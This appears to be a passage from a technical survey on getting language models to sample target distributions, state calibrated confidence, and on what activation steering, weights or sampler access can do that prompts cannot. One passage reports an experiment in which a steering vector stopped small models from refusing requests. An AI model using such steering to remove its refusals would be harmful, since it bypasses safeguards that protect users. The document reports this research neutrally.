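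Verbalized sampling applies the same idea to open-ended requests. The user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the next step, in which the user draws one joke from the list according to those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as a direct request. On the Pew questions, verbalized sampling did about as well as the plain request for a distribution, with a distance of 0.23.

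Part of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a request for all the answers in one response. The probabilities the model states can also be wrong. The final draw has to happen outside the model, because a model that picks from its own list has the same trouble choosing at random.

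### Accepting or rejecting a proposed answer

Verbalized rejection sampling leaves part of the random choice to the model. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues adapted it from rejection sampling, a standard statistical method, in *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025). It works as follows for a target of 70% A and 30% B.

1. A program flips a fair coin to propose A or B.
2. The prompt gives the model the target, the coin's probabilities and the proposed answer, and asks whether to accept it.
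3. If the model accepts, the proposal becomes the answer. If not, the program flips again.

The model should accept every A and 3/7 of the B's. Half of all proposals are then accepted A's and 3/14 are accepted B's, a ratio of 70:30. This takes an average of 1.4 proposals per answer.

The method tolerates some bias. If the model accepts B with probability a, the share of B among the accepted answers is a/(1 + a). Accepting 53% of the B's instead of 43% raises B's share from 30% to only about 35%, so roughly half of the error remains. For small errors, the remaining fraction is the square of the larger target probability, here 0.7² = 0.49. For a 99:1 target, nearly all of the error remains. For a fair coin, the model only has to accept everything, because the program's coin supplies the randomness. A model that makes the same decision every time still fails on 70:30, because it produces either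 100% A or an even split.

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 targets, from 0% to 100% in one-point steps, with 100 answers for each. For Llama 3.1 70B, the total variation distances added up to 19.81 with direct requests and 6.08 with rejection sampling. Even a perfect sampler would total about 3.1 by chance, so rejection sampling removed most of the avoidable error. It also more than halved the error in most cases for the three other models they tested.

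To see how much the outside coin contributed, the researchers always proposed the same answer and used the model's decision to accept or reject it as the random draw. The total was 11.86, so the wording accounts for part of the gain, and the coin and the algorithm account for the rest. It is unclear why the wording helps. Llama often calculated the acceptance probability incorrectly, yet when the prompt made it use the right formula, the full method did slightly worse, with a total of 7.36.

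### Building one choice from many characters

Misaki and Akiba propose String Seed of Thought, a method that needs no external source of randomness. They prompt the model to write a random string and then use it to choose. One common way is to add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after dividing by 10. For a 70:30 target, a remainder from 0 to 6 means A, and 7 to 9 means B. The randomness comes from the sampler, which now acts on many characters instead of one nearly certain answer.

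A coin flip shows why a long string helps. Let the answer be heads if the sum of the codes is even, and suppose each of n characters independently has an odd code with probability q. The probability of heads is then

½ + ½(1 − 2q)ⁿ

With q = 0.9, each character is heavily biased, but after 16 characters the probability of heads is within 1.5 percentage points of one half. Misaki and Akiba prove similar bounds for larger sets of answers. One of these bounds holds even if each character depends on the earlier ones, as long as every possible character keeps some minimum probability.

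They tested five models on simulating a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, in ten batches of 100 runs. With a plain request, GPT-4o scored the same as a model that always answers tails. With the random string, its typical error fell from 30 percentage points to about 13. DeepSeek-R1 came as close to the target as a standard random number generator does in 100 draws. The method was also competitive at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns in an opponent's moves. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often failed to do the arithmetic.

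Longer reasoning also made the strings more complex, even when Misaki and Akiba had a model write 100 of them one after another at temperature 0. Such strings can look random, but the same prompt would produce the same 100 again, so they can't make separate runs differ.

String Seed of Thought fails if the model writes nearly the same string in every run. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B kept starting its strings with "K7mP9xQ2", and that Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters. They tested the method on continuous distributions, for which it was not designed, and measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the answers and of the target. The gap can range from 0 to 1, and would be about 0.06 for a perfect sampler with their 200 draws. For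 random numbers between 0 and 1, the method reduced Claude Opus 4.6's gap from 0.72 to 0.24. For a gamma distribution, which is lopsided, it increased the gap from 0.56 to 0.91.

Guo and colleagues' own method has the model write two strings and compare them position by position. The model writes 1 where the first string's character has the higher character code, and 0 otherwise. If the two characters come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the higher code, no matter how lopsided that distribution is. Ties count as 0, so if 20% of the positions are ties, the probability of a 1 is 40% instead of 50%. The model reads the 16 digits as a binary fraction between 0 and 1 and converts it into a draw from the target distribution.

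This method had the lowest error in 24 of 25 combinations of model and target. Claude Opus 4.6 still had an error of 0.14 for numbers between 0 and 1, well above the level expected by chance. Most of the remaining error came from the strings rather than the arithmetic, and using strings generated by a program reduced it further.

### Random numbers from outside

The most reliable repair is to take the random number from a program. If the user knows the possible answers and their probabilities, the program can choose the answer and the model only has to carry out the choice. If the user doesn't know the probabilities, the model can state them and the program can draw from them. Jang and colleagues got the distance of 0.03 for stated probabilities this way, and most of that distance was sampling noise from using 200 draws.

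The program can also put a fresh random number or string into each prompt and let the model choose from there. This works at temperature 0, and it improved DeepSeek-R1's choices when Misaki and Akiba tried it. On uneven targets, strings that the model had written itself did better, perhaps because they were easier for it to work with. The model may ignore the number, however, so it is safer to have the program apply the rule too. GPT-4o followed the written procedure closely for a 70:30 target, but its answer matched its own random number in only 37.5% of runs for a uniform choice from 1 to 5, and in 20% for an uneven five-way target.

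Guo and colleagues object that a model that has to call a random number generator still can't choose at random on its own. Xiao and colleagues add that some systems have no access to tools. Both points are good reasons to study what models can do unaided, but they don't matter to a user who can run a few lines of code and needs the right proportions.

An outside generator is less useful when nobody can list the possible answers in advance, as with stories or names. In these cases, a random string can guide many small decisions within one response. On NoveltyBench, a test that counts how many of eight responses to the same request are really different, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.7 when the prompt simply asked for diversity and 6.2 with String Seed of Thought. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 gave 5.6. Guo and colleagues warn against using model-written strings for passwords, keys or anything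 with money at stake, because someone who knows the prompt may be able to predict them.

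## Can a prompt make a model's stated uncertainty calibrated?

A user can ask a model for a single answer and a percentage for how likely that answer is to be right. The stated confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. If the user knows the model's average accuracy, a simple instruction is enough to bring its average stated confidence into line with it. Making the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones is harder, and a prompt can do this only to the extent that something in the model or the prompt distinguishes them.

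### Different probabilities for one answer

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, asked Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering, which city was the first in the UK to be European City of Culture, in 1990. The correct answer is Glasgow, but in one run the model answered York and gave its confidence as 85.

The stated confidence of 85% is text that the model wrote, and it need not match the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of "York" in its answer. That probability was probably close to 100%, because the reasoning had already led to York. Neither number measures York's share of the answer distribution, which is how often the model would answer York if asked repeatedly. If it answered York in 24 of 50 runs, Glasgow in 15 and other cities in 11, York would have a token probability near 100%, a stated confidence of 85% and a share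 of 48%.

Token probabilities also depend on wording. In an example from *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a model had to name the type of lens that is thicker at the edges. "Concave" had a likelihood of 0.82 but "Concave lens" only 0.59, the same as the wrong answer "Convex". The probability that the model called an answer true was 0.32 for "Convex" and 0.00 for both correct wordings.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) takes this result as its starting point. Asking a model for its confidence also takes only one run and works on hosted models that don't return token probabilities.

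### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. To see what contributes to it, group the answers by stated confidence. Let wₖ be the share of answers with confidence pₖ, qₖ the accuracy among them, and ȳ the overall accuracy. Within a group, right answers cost (1 − pₖ)² and wrong ones cost pₖ², which averages to (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). Averaging over the groups, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does step by step, gives

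Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first sum is the reliability error, the penalty for confidences that differ from the accuracy of the answers they accompany. The sum after the minus sign is the resolution, the reward for giving different confidences to groups of answers with different accuracy. The last term, the base uncertainty, depends only on how many answers are right.

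Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the model can sort its answers into two groups of equal size, one 90% right and the other 30% right.

| Stated confidence | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every answer | 0.123 | 0 | 0.363 |
| 99% for the better group, 80% for the worse | 0.129 | 0.090 | 0.279 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 90% for the better group, 30% for the worse | 0 | 0.090 | 0.150 |

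A model told to say 60% every time has no reliability error, and it scores better than a model that distinguishes the groups but is overconfident about both. But a user can't tell from a constant 60% which answers to check.

Many studies report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between stated confidence and accuracy, usually computed over ten bands of confidence. Always stating 60% confidence would give an ECE of zero here. Another common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.5 for any constant confidence and 0.81 for both models that separate the groups. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that the AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so rescaling them does not change it.

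### What no instruction can add

Now sort the answers so finely that nothing in the model or the prompt distinguishes the answers within a group, and let r be the accuracy in an answer's group. The stated confidence c can differ between groups, and it can vary at random within one, but it cannot follow correctness within a group. Therefore

average of (c − y)² = average of (c − r)² + average of r(1 − r)

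An instruction about how to state confidence affects only the first term on the right. At best, it makes c equal r, which leaves the average of r(1 − r). That average equals the base uncertainty minus the variance of r, so the resolution cannot exceed the variance of r. In the example, the variance is 0.09, and no such instruction can bring the score below 0.15.

Other changes to the prompt can raise this ceiling. A relevant document or a request to reason gives the model more to base its judgments on, so it may separate answers that it previously couldn't. These additions may also change the answers themselves.

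*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes questions that models have almost no information to answer, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026, with four options. If nothing favours any option, r is 0.25 for every answer and the expected Brier score is at least 0.1875. The better models stated about 25% confidence on questions of this kind but were right far more than a quarter of the time, so the options must have contained clues that their stated confidence did not reflect.

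Removing the reliability error by having the model state the same confidence every time also requires knowing its accuracy in advance. Qwen3-14B was right in 73% of its answers on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA but in only 7% on SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions. If a prompt made it say 73% every time, its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated on TriviaQA but 66 percentage points too high on SimpleQA.

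### What current models state when asked

ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models, three times each. They asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, on a scale where 25 stood for a random guess. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Always saying 50% gives exactly 0.25 at any accuracy, so Flash-Lite would have done better by ignoring the questions when it stated its confidence.

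Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and gives 25% confidence each time. This baseline can mislead, because a model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence has no reliability error but still scores 0.25. Scores also varied with the amount of reasoning. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one, though some of this difference may come from better answers rather than better confidence estimates.

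Many models use only the top of the scale when stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. In the condition without buried evidence, the 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 82.9%. Subtracting 16 points from each confidence score would remove most of the reliability error but wouldn't help a user find the wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. It was close to calibrated without buried evidence and mildly overconfident with it.

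Overconfidence can be much worse on problems at the edge of a model's ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it succeeded on only 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.092 it would have scored by always answering 10.3%. The request itself encouraged overconfidence, because a model that selects problems by its own estimates will tend to pick those whose chances it overestimates.

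### How often the model repeats its answer

A model's answer distribution can be calibrated even if the prompt doesn't ask for a confidence estimate. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the most common answer's share of the responses as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments, varying the model, question set and response style. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion parameters.

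Their explanation starts from the training loss. If a model's most common answer is right only 60% of the time when its share is 70%, lowering the share to 60% on those questions would reduce the average log loss by the KL divergence between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3), about 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the shares are perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment reduces the loss. They assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn.

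The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before its first token, how likely it is to reach each answer. It usually can't do this for mathematics problems that it solves step by step. Base models that reasoned about such problems were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right even though many runs ended with a different one. Asking a base model to reason first can therefore improve its accuracy but worsen its calibration.

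Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident by this measure, which fits tuning's tendency to concentrate answers. In one line of Mistral models, the base version and a version tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the version trained on preferences. The theory predicts calibration only after training that minimises log loss, as pretraining and tuning on example answers do.

### Asking a model to summarise its own answers

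Sampling 50 responses takes a lot of compute, so a prompt that got the model to summarize its answer distribution in a single response would be useful. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether models can do this. They hid a word in a fresh answer from the model and had a second model predict it, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. A summary that contains the same information as the samples should lead to the same predictions. The score is the distance between the two predictions, so lower is better.

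| Model | Single answer at temperature 0 | Prompted summary | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 96 | 105 | 90 |

The scores are in thousandths and have no natural scale, so only comparisons between them are meaningful. Across 20 models, the prompted summaries did not consistently score better than a plain answer that mentions no alternatives, even though the researchers tried hard to improve the prompts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning about the possible answers didn't help either. With Qwen2.5 72B, the resulting summary offered alternatives on 36% of questions even though the sampled answers all agreed. But a plain answer isn't enough, because it mentions no alternatives and the samples disagreed on 46% of questions.

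The models did much better when they received 10 or 20 of their own sampled answers and summarised them. Software can run this procedure with prompts alone, but it has to generate the extra samples. Without those samples, the models had to work out proportions that appeared nowhere in the text, unlike a model that describes a distribution stated in its prompt.

### Hedging in words

Most users never ask for a percentage and judge a model's certainty by its tone. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used another model to rate how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared that rating with the share of 20 further responses that supported the claim. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between the two, with every level of support weighted equally. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Without special instructions, 16 models on ten datasets mostly scored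 around 0.5 or below.

Simple requests to express uncertainty raised the score by up to 0.2, and their wording made little difference. More elaborate strategies, such as worked examples, added at most 0.08 on average for any model. The most effective prompts told the model that it was good at judging its own certainty and listed examples of hedging. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.57 with a simple request and 0.75 with these prompts, while Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.53 to as much as 0.74. Without the statement about good judgement, GPT-4o-Mini reached only 0.69. Human raters preferred responses to the full prompts over responses to a simple request 83% of the time.

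The score can't show whether these gains came from hedging in the right places or just hedging more. A model that sounded half sure about everything would have an average gap of 0.25 and so score 0.75, as good as the best of these results. Under the simpler prompts, decisiveness correlated only weakly with support for most models, which suggests that much of the improvement came from a general change of tone.

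Faithfulness also differs from calibration. To be faithful, a model that gives the same wrong answer in every run should sound certain. Liu and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations between faithfulness and the usual calibration measures. One prompt, designed to improve factual calibration, has the model first list facts and reflect on them. It lowered faithfulness from between 0.5 and 0.6 to about 0.2.

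### Training and correction after the fact

Xi and colleagues found that a model's activations contain far more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. They used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to fit a probe, a linear formula that estimates whether an answer is right from the activations just before it. On EntityQuestions, another set of factual questions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.529, while the probe's estimates had an ECE of 0.014. The probe's Brier score was 0.097, about half the base uncertainty of 0.196. A lack of information therefore doesn't explain the poor stated confidence.

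They then compared two remedies. The first adjusts the model's stated confidences after it answers, using a rule fitted on TriviaQA that changes the numbers but keeps their order. For the second, they replaced the confidences in the model's own responses with the probe's estimates and trained the base version of the model on those edited responses. The trained model doesn't need the probe when it answers.

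| Qwen3-14B | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on three other sets | AUROC on those sets | Brier score on those sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence as stated | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Corrected afterwards | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Trained on the probe's estimates | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |

The correction worked very well on the kind of question it was fitted to, but much less well on others. On the other three sets, it scored worse than the roughly 0.17 that would come from always stating the model's average accuracy on each set. Training improved both the scale and the order of the confidences. The same training without the probe's estimates left the ECE on the other sets at 0.522, so the improvement came from those estimates.

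A user could write the correction rule into the prompt ("say 73 where you would have said 95"), but software applies such a rule more reliably, and either way the rule would fail on new kinds of question. A different prompt might still match the trained model, because the comparison used only one way of asking for confidence and nobody has proved that such a prompt is impossible. But Xi and colleagues cite evidence from Kumaran that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will answer or abstain better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If so, rewording the request may mostly change how readily the model commits to an answer.

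Training has its own difficulties. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning can reward only confidences that the model states, so a model that nearly always states the same few values has little chance to learn better ones. The paper proposes first training the model on examples to widen the range of values it states. Xi and colleagues also found some errors that none of the methods they tried detected. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option in all four orders of a multiple-choice question, the average confidence from each source was still between 0.65 and 0.89, with the probe at 0.67.

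### A cap on the stated probability

Policy can also keep a model from stating the right probability. In a clinical example from Mguni and colleagues, the right probability that a case is urgent is 0.9, but safety rules cap the model's estimate at 0.6, so the loss is at least 0.23 nats. By their second theorem, the average loss across cases is at least the average KL divergence between the ideal distribution and the closest permitted one. If the cap has this effect in one case in five, the average loss is at least 0.045 nats, however well the model can assess the cases.

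The minimum of 0.23 nats applies to every prompt only if the cap also applies to every prompt. In the theorem, the permitted set can depend on the context, which includes the prompt. Mguni and colleagues mention missing structured evidence as one possible reason for a cap, so a prompt that supplied test results might lift it. The damage also depends on what the model says when the right value is above the cap. If it says 0.6 only when the right value is 0.9, a user who knows this can convert the number back. If it says 0.6 for everything higher, the user cannot tell a patient at 0.65 from one at 0.95.

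There is little sign that deployed models have a general cap of this kind. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of confidences, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly stated either about 25% or more than 80%. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence of 98.5% also rules out a general cap at 0.6. However, the tests measured the models' confidence in their own answers, so they would have missed a cap that applies only to medical emergencies. Several OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models did refuse, on policy grounds, to name a particular word from a copyrighted book, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence.

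A direct test would state the frequency in the prompt, such as 90 urgent cases among 100 patients with the same findings, and vary both the frequency and the wording. A single reply of 0.9 would refute a fixed cap at 0.6. If replies rose with the stated frequency but stopped at 0.6 under every wording, that would be good evidence for the cap.

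## What can access to activations, weights or the sampler do that a prompt cannot?

A prompt can change only the text a model reads. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can also edit its activations, retrain its weights or change the logits before the sampler draws a token. The table compares what each kind of access could do to a single next-token distribution, assuming the user knows exactly what change to make.

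| Access | What it changes | Distributions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the text | separate points, one for each prompt |
| Activations | the hidden state | all that the output layer can produce |
| Weights | how text becomes logits | any single distribution without zeros |
| Sampler | the logits themselves | every distribution, with or without zeros |

### Only the sampler can rule an output out

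The softmax gives every token a positive probability, because exponentials are always positive. If all logits lie between −B and B, the numerator of a token's probability is at least exp(−B) and the denominator is at most V·exp(B). Therefore

P(i) ≥ exp(−2B)/V

In a model that normalises its hidden state, the length of that state is limited, so the same bound B on the absolute value of the logits holds for every prompt. This gives every token a minimum softmax probability, which is about 3 × 10^−23 for B = 20 and a vocabulary of V = 128,000 tokens. The instruction "never write X" can make the token X rare, but it can't lower its probability below this minimum.

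The bound also applies to the marker that ends a response. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that in any transformer of fixed depth with softmax attention, the probability of ending stays above some positive minimum however long the text gets. The model therefore stops eventually with probability 1, and no prompt can make it write forever. Without such a minimum, a model might never stop even if its probability of ending were positive at every step. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a recurrent network whose hidden state grows without limit. Its probability of ending is always positive but falls so fast that the network stops in only about 70% of runs.

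*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) describes masking, in which software sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity so that their probability is exactly zero. Masking also gets around the softmax bottleneck. For example, masking "queen" and "man" allows a fair choice between "king" and "woman" even if the four embeddings form an exact parallelogram. Software that can add any amount to any logit can produce any next-token distribution, because it controls V numbers instead of d. For the 70:30 request, it could subtract 13.9 from A's logit to reduce GPT-4o's gap from 14.75 to 0.85, and mask everything except A and B so that no other token becomes the most likely.

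Real samplers sometimes turn a tiny probability into zero without a mask. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(x) rounds to zero once x falls below about −104, so a token never appears if its logit is that far below the highest one. Random draws also have limited precision. According to the documentation of JAX, a library for numerical computing, its default 32-bit sampler is biased for events with a probability below about 10^−7, and a more precise setting lowers this limit to about 10^−14. Truncation has a much larger effect. With a top-P of 0.95, a prompt can make a token impossible at some position by pushing it out of the set of most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. But the cut-off depends on the text so far, so the same token may be available again one word later.

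Masking single tokens doesn't exclude a word that the model can produce from several different token sequences, let alone an idea. Grammar engines solve the problem for words by tracking the text so far and allowing only tokens that can still lead to a permitted string. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that this constrains what the decoder can emit but doesn't change the model's underlying probabilities. It doesn't guarantee that a generated program works correctly, or even that the model finishes writing it.

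Masking can also distort the proportions among the permitted outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with a grammar that permits 17 strings, all equally likely under the model. Suppose the model writes five random binary digits, and the grammar permits 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Both first digits are permitted, so the model starts with 0 in half of the runs, and the mask then forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore has probability 1/2 instead of 1/17, and the total variation distance from the uniform distribution over the 17 strings is 0.44. To correct this, the software would have to weight each first digit by the chance that the model would go on to complete a permitted string without the mask, which is 1/16 after 0 and 1 after 1.

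A caller without access to the logits can get the right proportions by discarding forbidden responses and asking again. In this example, that takes an average of about 1.9 attempts per permitted string. When permitted strings are very rare, this takes too many attempts to be practical.

### Why rare outputs matter

The difference between a tiny probability and zero matters when a model answers many requests. If an output has a one-in-a-million chance in each of a million independent responses, the chance that it appears at least once is

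1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

If an output has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each response, the chance that it appears at least once in three million responses is 95%. A test with 10,000 responses would have only a 1% chance of finding it. To have a 99% chance of a billion responses without the output, its probability would have to be about 10^−11. For a single token competing with one nearly certain alternative, that probability corresponds to a logit gap of about 25.

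Counting outputs gives little information about very small probabilities. If none of n responses contains the output, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that the count is almost always zero when the probability is far below 1/n, so it can't distinguish 10^−10 from 10^−20. Someone with access to the logits can compute a token's probability after a given prompt directly.

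Averaging over a wide range of prompts is harder, but scores computed by the model also help with this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, each requiring a higher score than the last. If each of ten steps has a one-in-ten chance given the previous step, the event has a probability of 10^−10, and no single step needs many samples.

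Real requests also differ in how likely they are to produce a given output. One request in a million might produce it every time, or every request might produce it one time in a million. The chance of seeing it in a million random requests is 63% in both cases, but repeating a single random request would almost never reveal it in the first case. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimated the probability separately for each request. They found that the largest probability grows predictably with the number of requests sampled, and used this to forecast rare behaviour for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

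### A dial instead of a list

Activation steering adds a vector, multiplied by a strength λ, to a model's activations while it runs, usually at one layer and every position. Researchers often find the vector by averaging the activations over prompts that show some behaviour, doing the same for prompts that don't, and subtracting one average from the other.

Activation steering can hit some target probabilities exactly because the steering strength λ can be any number. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.98 at λ = 0 and 0.20 at λ = 1, and otherwise answers B. The probability changes continuously with λ, so it must equal 0.7 for some λ between 0 and 1. Prompts are discrete, so there may be no prompt that gives exactly 0.7. However, steering only changes the hidden state, so it can't produce a distribution that the output layer rules out. A λ that is right for one request may also be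 wrong for the next.

### Do steered activations match any prompt?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering a model's activations almost surely puts it into internal states that no prompt produces. The title refers to the function from prompts to activations, which would be surjective if every possible activation came from some prompt.

The proof extends a theorem from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025), which shows that a transformer almost surely gives different prompts different hidden states at the last position. The transformer's components are smooth enough that, for any two prompts, the squared distance between these states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere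 or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Finding one choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. Random initial weights then give the two prompts different states with probability 1. The result still holds after training because a step of gradient descent can't map a region with volume onto a set without any.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the hidden states for about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no pair with identical states. Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers a prompt from the hidden states at every position of one layer. It works one token at a time, trying tokens until one produces the observed state. It reconstructed every 20-token prompt they tried on GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average.

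Mishra and colleagues replace one of the two prompts' states with a steered state. The steering vector comes from the model's own activations, so it is also a real-analytic function of the weights, and the same argument applies. Even if someone chooses a vector that makes a steered state match a natural one at some position, the states almost surely differ at the next. The proof assumes that the prompts used to compute the vector vary in length and don't all have the same token at any position. Chat-formatted prompts break the second assumption because they all open with the same markers. This probably doesn't matter, since whatever the two groups of prompts share tends to cancel when one group's activations are subtracted from the other's.

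To test the theorem, Mishra and colleagues steered three models with at most about a billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. One vector stopped the models from refusing requests and another changed their persona. SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, but failed at the first token when the activations were steered. When it was set to pick the nearest token at each position, it mostly returned the original prompt, and that prompt produced unsteered responses.

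The failure at the first token is weak evidence about prompts in general, because a model has only as many natural states after one token as it has vocabulary entries, and a steered state would be very unlikely to match one of them. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt is the same length as the original. A second test dropped this assumption and placed up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the request. In the Llama model, adding more examples moved the activations further from the steered ones.

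### From internal states to behaviour

Mishra and colleagues conclude that no prompt produces the same internal behaviour as steering. In a caption, they also claim that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. The theorem doesn't support this stronger claim, because different internal states can lead to nearly the same output. If token A's logit exceeds token B's by 14 in one state and by 18 in another, and all other tokens have negligible probability, the two next-token distributions differ by less than one part in a million. At temperature 0, both states produce A.

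By the injectivity theorem, "Answer in Spanish" and "Answer in Spanish." almost surely produce different hidden states, even though a user would consider the two instructions interchangeable. The standard is therefore so strict that no prompt could reproduce the effect of any other prompt.

With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model began to behave much as it did under steering, although its activations were further from the steered ones than before. In another trial, it copied a steered response word for word from the prompt, and the activations still didn't match. Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence that prompting and steering work by different mechanisms, which is plausible. The results also show that different activations can produce the same output.

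Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered state. Their theorem also doesn't cover models whose numbers are rounded to a small set of values, though a test with a 4-bit version of Llama gave similar results. Nor does it cover soft prompts, which can be any vectors. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that the building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective when their inputs can be any vectors. Yet in a preliminary trial by Mishra and colleagues, soft prompts of up to 15 vectors failed to reproduce the steered responses, so either these prompts were too restricted or the search missed a solution.

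### One scale for prompting and steering

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* extends its account of examples as evidence to steering, which it treats as a change in the prior of a concept such as a persona. Prompting and steering then move the same internal belief, and their effects add up on the scale of log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

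Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, b is the starting log odds, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. With no steering and no examples, the probability of the behaviour is about 2%. Sixteen examples add 4 to the log odds, which raises the probability to 50%. A steering vector with a·m = 4 has the same effect. Using both raises the probability to 98%, as 64 examples alone would.

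The researchers tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say something that fits a persona. They fitted the constants at some steering strengths and predicted the answers at others. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona the more likely one.

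This is compatible with the theorem about steered states, because the formula describes a single probability, while a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers. If a user cares only about that probability, examples can replace the vector, at least for these personas. The formula fits averages over many questions rather than individual answers, and it no longer describes the effect of steering when the vector becomes too large. In some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

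Activation steering can also imitate prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering vectors to reproduce a prompt's effect on activations. It reports that different sets of vectors can come similarly close to the prompted activations, so a successful set doesn't necessarily reveal how the prompt works at a given layer.

### Training a model to match distributions

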